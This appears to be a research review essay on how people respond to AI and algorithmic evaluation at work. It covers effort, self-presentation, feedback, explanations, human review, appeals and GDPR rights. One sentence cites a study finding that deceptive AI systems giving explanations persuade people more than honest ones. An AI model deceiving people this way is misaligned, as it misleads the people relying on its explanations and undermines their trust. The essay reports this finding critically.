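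A single verdict may matter even less to people who have used AI hundreds of times, because they have other evidence about it and may have learned that some systems are good and others bad. But people may now think of hiring software, chatbots and government algorithms as a single thing called AI, which would make them more likely to generalise from one to the others. Familiarity may not prevent this, since the technology workers Longoni studied also generalised. Politics could also strengthen the connection. Margalit and Raviv found no significant difference between Republicans' and Democrats' views on AI policy in their sample, but they warn that this may not last.

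Attitudes to AI can worsen even as its use spreads. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of about 1,500 people in Switzerland before ChatGPT's release and a similar number afterwards, and found that acceptance of AI had fallen. University of Ljubljana researchers found that the share of internet users in Slovenia who used generative AI rose from 51% in 2025 to 80% in May 2026, and that concern about AI's future also grew. *People Who Use AI More Also Dislike It Most, Study Reveals* (Sheera, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which young Americans used AI more than other age groups but were also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

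These surveys cannot show that using AI causes people to dislike it, because news coverage and fears about jobs changed over the same period. They are consistent with Margalit and Raviv's finding that contact with an algorithm does not by itself make people more supportive of AI in government. Repeating the experiment today, with questions about AI in hiring added to the policy survey, would test whether the null result still holds and whether it depends on how similar the AI uses in the survey are to the one participants experienced.

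### Repeated experience

Most people who face AI supervisors will receive many verdicts. Under the carry-over model, their source matters. A worker learns more about what such systems have in common from rejections by ten employers' systems than from ten low scores from one employer's software, which are mostly evidence about that software. Even small effects of single verdicts could then add up.

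Recent studies show that opinions can shift with repeated use, but their participants talked to an AI rather than being judged by one. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to then choose an AI over a human for the same purpose. As in Longoni's studies, the effect carried over to a very similar situation. Participants chose immediately after the conversation, though, so the preference may not have lasted.

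Feelings about AI may also fade over longer periods. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. On average, their positive attitudes to AI fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17, while they reported growing more dependent on it. A single scale from "against AI" to "for AI" would have shown little of this change, because the two declines nearly cancel out.

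In a long study, a group's attitudes can also appear to change because some participants leave. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four waves of interviews with museum professionals about AI, held from 2023 to 2026. The number of participants fell from 23 to 19, and one of those who left had been among the strongest critics, so the group would have seemed more accepting even if nobody had changed their mind.

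## How AI evaluation changes work and behaviour

In Margalit and Raviv's study, workers kept their views on AI policy but put less effort into a task that an algorithm had assigned. Employers may care more about that effort than about workers' opinions. Someone who knows that an AI will judge her may work differently beforehand, and may change again once she learns the verdict. Before the verdict, she has only her beliefs about AI to go on, so a real system and an invented one should affect her in the same way. Afterwards, she can also react to how harshly it judged her and whether its comments helped.

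### Effort before any verdict

In July and August 2025, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 2,280 Americans on Prolific to spend a few minutes on a good cause. The 1,491 who agreed then learned that they would write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. Some read that a group of people would score the message from 0 to 100, others that an AI would. Both statements were true, and the AI was GPT-4. Some volunteers could also earn a cent per point, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers timed the writing without announcing it. These are the average times in seconds:

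| | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 294 | 287 |
| Bonus | 336 | 313 |

The 7-second gap without a bonus could easily be chance, and the 23-second gap with one is borderline (p = 0.09). A comparison the researchers had planned in advance gave clearer results. Before the task, participants rated how much priority the US government should give to food shortages. Those who gave below-average ratings spent 36 fewer seconds writing for GPT-4 without a bonus and 40 fewer with one, a drop of 12% to 14%. Those who gave higher ratings showed no detectable drop.

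The two groups differed significantly, but part of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers' argument does not predict that the more committed volunteers would write for longer when GPT-4 was the judge. The overall gap without a bonus was only 7 seconds, which implies that they did, by roughly 20 seconds if the groups were equal in size.

The lost time made little measurable difference to the quality of the messages. Another 1,000 people rated them, and an extra 162 seconds of writing was associated with a rating only about 2 points higher out of 100. When GPT-4 was the judge, raters scored messages from less committed volunteers without a bonus 3.5 points lower, which is more than the lost time would explain. These volunteers also spent 16% less time on an optional extra task, thinking up hashtags for the campaign.

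The bonus made people write for longer but did not close the gap in writing time between those judged by GPT-4 and those judged by humans. One reason may be that a bonus makes the judge's accuracy more important, and a volunteer who doubts that GPT-4 can recognise a good message has little reason to work harder for a higher score. On a scale from 0 to 10, volunteers rated GPT-4 about 1 point lower than human judges at identifying effective messages. Adjusting for this belief reduced the gap among less committed volunteers from 41 seconds to about 31, so most of it remains unexplained. The bonus was also small, and a larger one might have had a different effect. At a cent per point, writing for nearly three more minutes was associated with about 2 cents more pay, not counting a slim chance of the $10 prize.

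### Guessing what an AI wants

People also adapt the content of their work to what they think the judge rewards. Abel and colleagues asked volunteers what would earn a good score. About a third of those judged by humans chose emotional language and anecdotes over statistics, compared with about a quarter of those judged by GPT-4.

For one group without a bonus, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to consider how sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable each message was, and told the volunteers this. More than half of this group then expected emotional language to score well. But the group did not consider GPT-4 a fairer or more effective judge than other volunteers did, and did not spend longer writing. They apparently did not believe that GPT-4 could recognise the human qualities it had been told to look for.

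Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who expect an AI to assess them present themselves as more analytical because they believe it particularly values analytical qualities. They ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025).

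*Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) describes several of these studies. In a pilot on the freelancing site Upwork, the researchers advertised for an event planner and told applicants that either a person or a machine would review their applications. Before any review took place, applicants who expected a machine rated themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In another study, people applying to join an exclusive research pool that offered real money ranked eight qualities by how well each described them, again before anyone had judged them. Those expecting an AI put the analytical qualities at the top.

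The researchers also tested their explanation by changing the belief directly. They asked some participants to imagine a computer program that understood emotions and to write down why a machine might be good at this. These participants no longer exaggerated their analytical side. This is better evidence than a mediation analysis because the researchers randomised the belief. When participants expected an AI to do the first screening and a human to make the final decision, they still exaggerated their analytical side, but less.

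Such exaggeration can change who gets selected. In a simulation by Goergen and colleagues, more than a quarter of the people who reached a strict cutoff for analytical thinking under AI assessment would have missed it under human assessment. An employer who ranks candidates and takes the top ten would be less affected, because the order changes only if some people exaggerate more than others. Younger people and those who fear negative evaluation did change their answers more, so they would move up the ranking.

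People can also guess wrongly about what a judge wants. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 Americans on Prolific in November 2024 to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. The captions had to be interesting, effortful and accurate, and 150 to 400 characters long. Participants knew whether ChatGPT or a graduate student would grade their captions. A caption earned $1 if it was in the top 30% for its photograph among participants with the same kind of judge. Both GPT-4o and three graduate students in fact graded every caption, but participants saw no grades while they worked.

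| Average per caption | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o's grade out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to evaluate their captions wrote more in less time. Almog and colleagues suggest that people writing for a human kept their captions short because they thought a human would prefer it. If so, the writers were mistaken, since an extra 100 characters was associated with about 1 more point from the graduate students who scored the captions but only half a point more from GPT-4o.

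The researchers conclude that AI evaluation lowered quality, because among captions of equal length, both kinds of grader preferred those written for a human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. But the choice of judge also affected length, which was part of what made a caption good. Without the adjustment for length, the graduate students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, so an employer who paid per caption and relied on human graders would have seen no loss of quality.

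The increase in pasting suggests that people used outside tools more when they expected an AI judge. Pasted captions on average received higher grades from the graduate students, so pasting does not explain the lower quality at equal length. The evidence for the increase is weaker than the number of captions implies, because 26 people, who pasted text in at least 18 of the 20 rounds, produced most of the pasted captions. The result therefore depends heavily on how many of them happened to be in each group. The simple comparisons of length and time have the same problem, because they seem to treat each of the 4,160 captions as the work of a different person.

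Participants also rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, apart from the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. This fits Yalcin's finding that approval from an algorithm pleases people less, and may be why participants judged by ChatGPT took less care.

Even a real drop in quality might be worth accepting for an employer, since GPT-4o graded all the captions for $11.67, while the graduate students cost $6,480 and took an average of 54 hours each.

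### Rules set before the work begins

Automated systems usually apply criteria chosen in advance, whereas a manager can look at the work before deciding what is good enough. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) tested, without using any AI, whether this difference alone affects effort.

Strobel paired 254 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 254 managers. Each worker started with 120 points, worth $1.20, and could give up any number of them as a stand-in for effort. The manager received twice the number given up. The worker earned a bonus of 120 points if the number given up reached a threshold chosen by the manager. In the "automated" version, the manager had to choose the threshold before seeing how many points the worker had given up. In the other version, the manager chose it afterwards. Workers decided how much to give up in each version before learning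 the threshold.

Workers gave up about 62 points on average when the manager would decide afterwards, and 51 when the process was automated, with a threshold fixed in advance. Whether the manager or a random draw had chosen the automated version made no significant difference. Perceived fairness does not explain the drop either, since 84% of workers called the flexible process fair and 81% the automated one.

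Expectations provide a better explanation. Workers thought that the fixed threshold would be about 11 points lower, almost exactly the amount by which they reduced their effort. Strobel suggests that they expected managers to compensate for the rigid rule by making it more lenient. Managers actually set similar thresholds in both versions, averaging 68 points overall. A worker who gave up 50 points in the belief that this was enough would have ended with

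120 − 50 + 120 = 190 points

if the belief was right, but with only 70 points if the threshold was 68. Workers stated their expectations after deciding how much to give up, and earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) used a real task in an online experiment. The 244 participants, nearly all students in Vienna, dragged sliders to the midpoint of a line for five rounds of 90 seconds. For each correct slider, the worker and a partner who acted as manager each earned 12 points, worth 6 euro cents. Before each round, either the partner or an algorithm decided whether to impose a minimum target. A worker who missed the target earned nothing. The target was 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, and workers averaged about 28. The algorithm chose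 at random with even odds, but participants did not know how it decided.

Over the five rounds, workers placed 2.4 more sliders when their partner imposed a target than when their partner did not. When the algorithm imposed one, they placed only 0.2 more, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The difference between these two effects was borderline (p < 0.10), and a preplanned analysis of the first round alone found no effects. Partners also chose when to impose a target, so rounds with and without one may have differed in other ways.

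Workers under the algorithm averaged 29.2 sliders, compared with 28.1 for those under a human, but they had already led by 1.7 in a practice round. The experiment therefore suggests that a target set by an algorithm motivates people less than one set by a person, but not that it discourages them. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite three recent meta-analyses in which automated monitoring increased stress but did not consistently improve performance.

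### After the verdict

A week after the fundraising task, Abel and colleagues told their volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median and whether it was one of the 20 best. The 1,331 who returned could then write slogans for the campaign without pay. The table compares how long people spent writing slogans after a verdict from GPT-4 and after the same verdict from human judges. A minus sign means less time after GPT-4's verdict.

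| | Below the median | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus in the first task | −13 seconds | +10 seconds |
| Bonus in the first task | −6 seconds | −6 seconds |

The researchers emphasise the drop of about 20% after bad news from GPT-4. Together with the increase after good news, this drop gives a statistically significant interaction of 22 seconds. However, the interaction was almost exactly zero among volunteers who had worked for a bonus. Chance is a plausible explanation, unless bad news from an AI for some reason discourages only people who worked for free.

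The verdicts were also real, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4 and the human judges probably disagreed about which messages were good, so they may have placed different people below the median. Even among volunteers whose messages were judged above the median, ratings of GPT-4 were lower than ratings of human judges. The gap was about 0.8 points on both fairness and effectiveness among those who had worked without a bonus. Among those who had worked for a bonus, it was about 0.7 points on fairness but only about 0.4 on effectiveness.

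In a 2023 laboratory experiment by Brice Corgnet, summarised by Strobel, a human or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive one, while human managers could choose freely. Workers reacted more negatively to dismissal by a human. Those who kept their places generally performed better when a human had chosen them, though for most tasks this difference was not significant. The pattern resembles Yalcin's, in which good news was less valuable when an algorithm made the decision, but bad news was no worse.

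In the Minecraft experiment by Dong and colleagues, workers made three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe and were rated after each one. The AI that applied fixed rules paid 40% less than human managers, yet workers under it were not significantly less motivated. After each attempt, workers reported how much they had enjoyed the task, how hard they had tried, how pressured they had felt and how much choice they had had. They did this before seeing the rating for that attempt, so only their first report came before any rating or pay.

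Dong and colleagues warn that AI managers could allow "silent exploitation", in which workers accept lower pay without protest, but the evidence for this is limited.

The 40% cut applied only to the bonus, which averaged 29 cents per attempt under human managers and 18 cents under the AI. All workers also received $7.80 for taking part, so total pay over three attempts was about $8.67 under human managers and $8.34 under the AI, a difference of only 4%. Workers could not talk to one another, so those under the AI could not learn that human managers paid larger bonuses, as colleagues in a real workplace probably would.

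Motivation may have fallen slightly under both AIs. The estimated drops were 0.07 under the first AI and 0.14 under the second, harsher one, and their confidence intervals largely overlapped. Only the second drop was statistically significant, but that does not show that motivation held up under the first AI. Motivation was also self-reported, and people can say they are trying as hard as ever while doing less.

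### Useful feedback with an unwelcome label

Workers in the Minecraft experiment always knew whether their manager was an AI, so their reactions combine the effect of knowing this with the effect of the manager's judgements. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, separated these effects in a field experiment at a large financial services company.

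The participants were 265 recently hired employees who phoned customers about overdue debts. For a month, each made 100 calls a day and received a daily email about mistakes in the previous day's calls, with suggestions for what to say instead. Either a working AI system or one of six experienced managers wrote the feedback. Separately, the company varied whether the email attributed the feedback to the AI or to a manager, so it misinformed about half the employees. The table shows the average amount each employee collected per day, in local currency.

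| | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's. Tong and colleagues call this the *deployment effect*. Employees who believed their feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, which is the *disclosure effect*. This loss was similar whether the AI or a manager had written the feedback. Among employees who knew who had written their feedback, those with AI feedback collected about 7% more than those with a manager's.

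The AI gave more detailed feedback than the managers, even though the company limited it to five calls per employee per day, the same number the managers reviewed. The AI's emails identified about 24 mistakes on average, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and offered nearly two suggestions for each mistake, compared with just over one.

Employees seem to have learned more from the AI's feedback when they thought a manager had written it. By the fourth week, these employees had stopped making about 18 of the mistakes it identified in the first week, compared with 14 for those who knew an AI had written it. In a survey, employees who believed their feedback came from the AI trusted it less and worried more about being replaced.

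The size of these effects may not carry over to other companies. Employees' earlier performance, the source of their feedback and a few other characteristics explained 96% of the variation in how much debt they collected. That is a remarkably close fit given that employees phoned randomly assigned customers, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable. The managers who gave feedback also had no say in promotions or dismissals. If they had, employees might have feared the AI more or paid closer attention to it.

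Tong and colleagues found a smaller disclosure effect among employees who had been at the company longer. They suggest using AI feedback for experienced staff and human feedback for newcomers. But no one in the experiment had worked there for more than seven months, so it provides very little evidence about long-serving employees.

### Pushing back against a bot

Wikipedia's volunteer editors could change the system that judged them, unlike the participants in these experiments, who could only change how hard they worked. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study by Jason Thatcher and four colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, of how editors reacted to ClueBot in 2010. ClueBot automatically removed edits it classified as vandalism. It caught about 70% of vandalism at the time, and it sometimes removed edits by people who had meant no harm.

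The researchers analysed several weeks of public debate during the bot's approval process. Editors objected to the bot, and its developers refined its rules and limited its authority. Error rates later fell. The study had no comparison group with human moderators, so it cannot show how much of the opposition came from the judge being a bot. People who join such debates may also feel more strongly than those who stay away. The case shows that workers who object to an AI judge may put their effort into changing it. A half-hour experiment leaves no room for this behaviour, and an employer who recorded only the workers' output would not see it.

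### Why the results conflict

The experiments used different kinds of judge and different ways of paying people, and they measured behaviour at different points.

| Experiment | Judge in the AI condition | What pay depended on | Verdict seen first | Difference from the human condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, first task | GPT-4 | Nothing, or score and rank | No | 7 to 23 seconds less writing |
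| Almog and colleagues | GPT-4o | Rank | No | 22 more characters, 9 fewer seconds |
| Strobel | Manager's threshold, fixed in advance | Reaching the threshold | No | 11 points less effort |
| Dorner and Fellner-Röhling | Random draw | Output, if above any target | From round two, through earnings | Targets had about 2 sliders less effect |
| Dong and colleagues | Working AI with fixed rules | The judge's rating | From round two | No significant drop in motivation |
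| Tong and colleagues | Working AI, its label varied separately | Not part of the experiment | Daily | 13% gain from AI feedback, 5% loss from the label |

Lee's distinction between mechanical and human skills suggests that AI evaluation should do more harm when quality is a matter of taste. The fundraising messages fit this prediction. But the employees in Tong's study also performed worse when they thought an AI was judging them, even though the company measured their performance in money.

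Another difference, which may matter more, is that tasks without a single correct answer let people respond in several ways at once. A caption writer can write more, take less care or paste text from elsewhere, whereas a slider is either in the right place or not. In Almog's experiment, people who expected an AI to judge their captions wrote longer ones but spent less time on them, so length alone would suggest that AI evaluation makes people more diligent, and time alone would suggest the opposite. Abel's main measure was time, which also fell under AI evaluation, so the two experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest.

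How people are paid determines which beliefs about the judge affect their effort. Strobel's workers had to reach a threshold, so expecting a low one gave them a reason to do less. Almog's participants competed against people with the same kind of judge, so expecting leniency should not have affected their effort, because the judge would have been just as lenient towards their rivals. In an earlier pilot, Almog and colleagues paid for captions that reached a set grade, and the results were similar, so beliefs about leniency were probably not the main cause there either.

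Experiments also differ in whether participants could benefit from the AI's feedback. In Tong's experiment the AI label reduced performance by about 5%, and participants in Abel's spent 2% to 7% less time writing when they expected GPT-4 to judge their work. The losses are similar in size, though the measures differ. Only Tong's participants received detailed advice, and only in that experiment did the gain from using AI outweigh the loss. Abel's and Almog's participants could not have benefited in this way, because the researchers measured their work before they received any feedback. An employer that uses AI to score people without telling them how to improve may therefore get no gain to offset the loss.

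### When stated dislike and behaviour diverge

People's opinions of AI evaluation do not always predict how hard they work under it. In Abel's study, the more committed volunteers rated GPT-4 as poorly as the less committed ones did, but AI evaluation did not reduce their writing time. They may have cared enough about hungry people to write a good message whoever scored it. Volunteers who used AI several times a week thought GPT-4 a more effective judge than other volunteers did, but AI evaluation reduced their writing time at least as much.

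The pattern was similar for donations. Of the people who rated the messages, 30% said they would be less likely to donate to an organisation that used AI to choose its appeals, and 3% said they would be more likely. When the volunteers who had written the messages could donate part of their own earnings, those judged by GPT-4 gave about 5% less than those judged by humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is loose because the two groups answered different questions, but a 5% drop would be compatible with the raters' answers if many people each gave a little less or a few gave nothing.

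People can also change their behaviour without changing their opinions. The workers in Strobel's study considered the automated process about as fair as the flexible one and were about as confident of earning a bonus, but they reduced their effort by a sixth, which their employer would not have foreseen from a staff survey.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling found a third combination, in which people worked harder under the judge they liked less. Only targets imposed by a worker's partner raised output, but exploratory questions suggested that workers resented these targets more than those imposed by the algorithm. After the slider task, each worker received 100 points and could send any number to the partner. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the partner decided how many to return, so sending points required trust. Workers whose partner had imposed targets were less likely to send any.

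## Explanations, human review and appeals

An employer that rejects people by algorithm can still choose what to tell them, whether to have a person check the decision, and whether to allow appeals. Researchers have tested all three, mostly by asking whether people consider the decision fairer. Few have asked whether the decisions become more accurate. A good explanation may lead a rejected applicant to accept a mistake that a successful appeal would correct.

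### Explaining a disappointing grade

René Kizilcec took the idea for his experiment from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students complained, and the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically. The promise satisfied them, but seeing both the original and adjusted grades upset them again.

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested the same sequence in an online course on Coursera. The 103 learners he analysed each submitted an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from other learners. An algorithm combined the peer grades, correcting for harsh, generous or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned learners to see only their final grade, the grade and an explanation of how the algorithm had adjusted it, or both of these and each peer's original grade.

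Learners then answered four questions about the grading, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted learners as disappointed if their final grade was more than 2 points below the one they had given themselves.

| What learners saw | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

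Disappointed learners trusted the grading much less than others when they saw only the grade. This gap disappeared when learners also saw the explanation, but returned when they saw the peers' grades as well (p = 0.035 for the interaction).

Kizilcec concludes that the explanation restored disappointed learners' trust and made no difference to the others. But average trust rose by 0.70 points among disappointed learners and fell by 0.48 among the others, which together narrowed the gap by 1.18. The cells of the table average about 17 people each, so neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. One of the four trust questions asked how well learners understood the grading, which an explanation should improve even if nobody finds the grade fairer.

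Kizilcec suggests that the original grades confused learners or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The grades may also have given learners a good reason for doubt by showing when their peers disagreed widely. In earlier research that Kizilcec cites, about a third of median peer grades were more than 10% away from the instructor's, although algorithmic adjustment reduces such errors. The short explanation may have kept people content partly because it left out the evidence of disagreement.

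### Learning what an algorithm predicted

Disclosing a score can also change how people behave. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) gives the example of a new employee who learns that an algorithm predicted he would perform poorly and that the manager hired him anyway.

In their experiment, 566 online participants played the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 points or hand them all to the borrower, in which case they tripled to 30. The borrower then decided how many to return. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the investor gained only if the borrower returned more than 10. Most borrowers read that a machine-learning model or a group of human experts had used their survey answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 points. They also read whether the investor had seen the prediction. A control group, which wasn't told about any prediction,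 returned 12.15 points on average. The table shows what the others returned.

| Source of prediction | Investor saw it | Predicted to return more than 10 | Predicted to return 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

Borrowers' behaviour moved towards the algorithm's prediction, mainly when the prediction was wrong. Bauer and Gill used a survey question about returning favours to estimate how each borrower would otherwise have behaved. When the investor had seen the prediction, generous borrowers whom the algorithm had labelled selfish returned 9.49 points, compared with 13.73 for generous borrowers in the control group. Selfish borrowers whom it had labelled generous returned 12.46, compared with 9.41 for selfish borrowers in the control group. Correct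 predictions made no significant difference.

Because people adjusted to the predictions, the algorithm was about 19% more accurate than it was for the control group. An employer could mistake this effect for proof that its software judges people well. Suppose the software labels 20 new employees as weak and is wrong about ten of them. If four of those ten try less hard after seeing the label, 14 of the 20 will perform poorly, and the software will appear 70% accurate instead of 50%.

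The source of the prediction affected how much borrowers returned only when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. Borrowers then returned 9.13 points if the prediction came from the algorithm and 12.03 if it came from experts. Bauer and Gill suggest that borrowers saw ignoring the experts as a real act of trust, which they felt obliged to reciprocate. Borrowers believed that investors trusted the experts more, but investors expected both sources to be about equally accurate.

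Participants chose an amount for each possible prediction before learning which one was theirs. Considering the predictions together may have encouraged them to respond differently to each. The results also apply only to borrowers who were selected, since a borrower has nothing to return unless someone invests. Among these borrowers, disclosure improved behaviour after a good score and worsened it after a bad one. A rejected applicant might also aim lower after seeing a bad score, but the experiment did not test this.

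### Human oversight and the right to contest

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied explanation, human oversight and appeals in one experiment. They asked 267 people about a bank's algorithm that had rejected a loan application from a fictional customer called Kim. Some participants read how much each piece of information had counted and what would have got the loan approved. Some read that a bank employee checked decisions when the algorithm was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim had no right to appeal, could object and send more information, or could ask for a new person to make a new decision.

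The explanation raised ratings of informational fairness, and the right to appeal raised those of procedural fairness. The two kinds of appeal had about the same effect. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness ratings, and the data were about seven times as likely if it had no effect as if it had one. In an exploratory analysis, participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved.

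The measured benefit of appeals comes partly from the questionnaire itself. One of its seven questions on procedural fairness was about whether the decision could be corrected on appeal, and the effect was by far the largest on that question. Participants also rated how much of a voice Kim had, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 without an appeal and −0.81 or −0.65 with one, so most of them apparently still thought that Kim had little say. Kim never got the loan and the participants were onlookers, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to approval or to decisions about themselves.

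Oversight may matter more when the human has more power. Lavanchy and colleagues found that people rated hiring by an algorithm alone as less fair than hiring by a human with help from an algorithm. In Kim's study, by contrast, the bank's algorithm made the decisions, and an employee stepped in only when the algorithm's confidence was low.

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 223 people were asked about a city that looked for illegal holiday rentals using either AI alone or a person working with AI. Participants rated the person and AI together as more able and more benevolent than AI alone. Adding a person affected perceived fairness indirectly, through ratings of the decision-maker's ability and integrity. As is usual in mediation analysis, this indirect effect may not be causal,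 because the experiment measured those ratings but did not vary them independently.

### What job seekers would choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers which of two hiring systems they would prefer to have evaluate them. Each person made eight choices, and the systems' features varied randomly. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system.

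| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
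| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed with the system's error rate. If they wanted appeals because they correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

Judging by their choices, job seekers valued each percentage point of wrongful rejections avoided at about 1.4 points (28.5 ÷ 20). An appeal that corrected half of all wrongful rejections would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants if the system's error rate were 10%, and 15 if it were 30%, so it should be worth about 14 points more in the worse system. In the researchers' test, the difference was less than 3 points in either direction. Job seekers still valued having an appeal, but on this reasoning they must have expected it to fix no more than about one mistake in ten.

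Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt conclude that applicants may value an appeal partly for its own sake, for instance because it shows respect. They acknowledge other explanations, namely that people may doubt that appeals work in a system full of mistakes, or may assume that a company offering one makes fewer mistakes than it admits. Many participants probably just liked the idea of an appeal and didn't reason this way.

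The choices were hypothetical, and participants made them without knowing whether they would be selected or rejected. Participants also didn't have to spend the time and effort that a real review takes.

### Algorithms described as blind

Employers can also describe an algorithm in a way that makes it seem fairer before anyone is judged. Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, asked 575 full-time US workers to imagine a job advert from a company that screened applicants with AI. Everyone read that the algorithms upheld fair recruiting. Three of the four groups also read something more specific, and the groups then rated procedural fairness from 1 to 5:

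| Additional message | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 3.35 |
| The algorithms are blind to race, gender, age and similar characteristics | 3.57 |
| Black and white applicants have similar chances of an interview | 3.31 |
| Qualified Black and white applicants have similar chances of an interview | 3.39 |

Describing the algorithms as blind raised the rating by about 0.3 standard deviations. The effect was significant among women and nonbinary participants but not among men. However, Morse and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so these results do not establish that the groups responded differently.

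They also report that the last message made the algorithms seem less fair than no message at all, but the averages do not support this. Their regression compares each group with the average of all four groups, and the popular "blind" message raised that average. Participants who read either message about interview chances were not significantly more likely than those who read no message to say that the algorithms ensured equal outcomes or opportunities. These messages may have failed because they added little to the general promise.

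According to Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair*, the "blind" message also made people more motivated to apply. But in the paper, average interest in applying rose from 2.86 to 2.97 out of 5, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). No participant received a hiring decision, so the experiment cannot show whether the message would help selected people, rejected people or both.

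Removing gender from the algorithm made workers in Dargnies's study more likely to choose it, whereas calling the process fair had no detectable effect in Esch's experiment. But a specific claim can also fail, as the description of GPT-4's human criteria did in Abel's study.

An algorithm that does not use gender or race can still treat people unequally. Morse and colleagues point out that other data can carry the same information. For example, a career break for childcare may reveal an applicant's gender. An employer can detect this problem by comparing selection rates between groups, yet participants did not find algorithms that made this comparison any fairer.

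### Persuasive explanations of wrong decisions

People can be satisfied with explanations that tell them little. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes work by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people noticed when an explanation was missing but sometimes accepted an empty one. Some rejected applicants might accept "Your application did not meet our criteria" as an explanation. False explanations can also persuade people. In research on misinformation, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found that people believed deceptive systems more than honest ones.

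Suppose a company rejects 100 applicants, 20 of them by mistake, and corrects every mistake that someone appeals. If 30% of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal, and 30% of the others, the company corrects six mistakes. If a soothing letter cuts both rates to 10%, the company corrects only two, although applicants would probably say in a survey that they were more content. A useful explanation would make the 20 wrongly rejected applicants more likely to appeal and the other 80 less likely. Researchers cannot tell a soothing letter from a useful one by looking at fairness ratings.

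*Let's Get You Hired* (2025) reports that job seekers gave an AI system that explained hiring decisions a fairness rating 40% higher than the one they gave the conventional hiring they had experienced. They were comparing a prototype with their memories of real applications. The higher rating also does not show that deserving applicants were hired.

Explanations can also distract the people supposed to catch mistakes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who decided whether to follow an AI's recommendations said they valued its explanations. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, and they accepted about as many recommendations as before. A recruiter reviewing a rejection might read the software's reasons instead of the application. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite research in which human reviewers deferred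 to the recommendations they were meant to check, and a study in which human intervention made automated decisions less accurate. Adding a reviewer may therefore please applicants without correcting many mistakes.

### Rights under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect someone. Where an exception allows such a decision, Article 22 generally still lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Yurrita and colleagues explain that the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the result. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. An applicant has a stronger claim to these protections if software rejects her before anyone reads her application than if a recruiter rejects her after considering a score.

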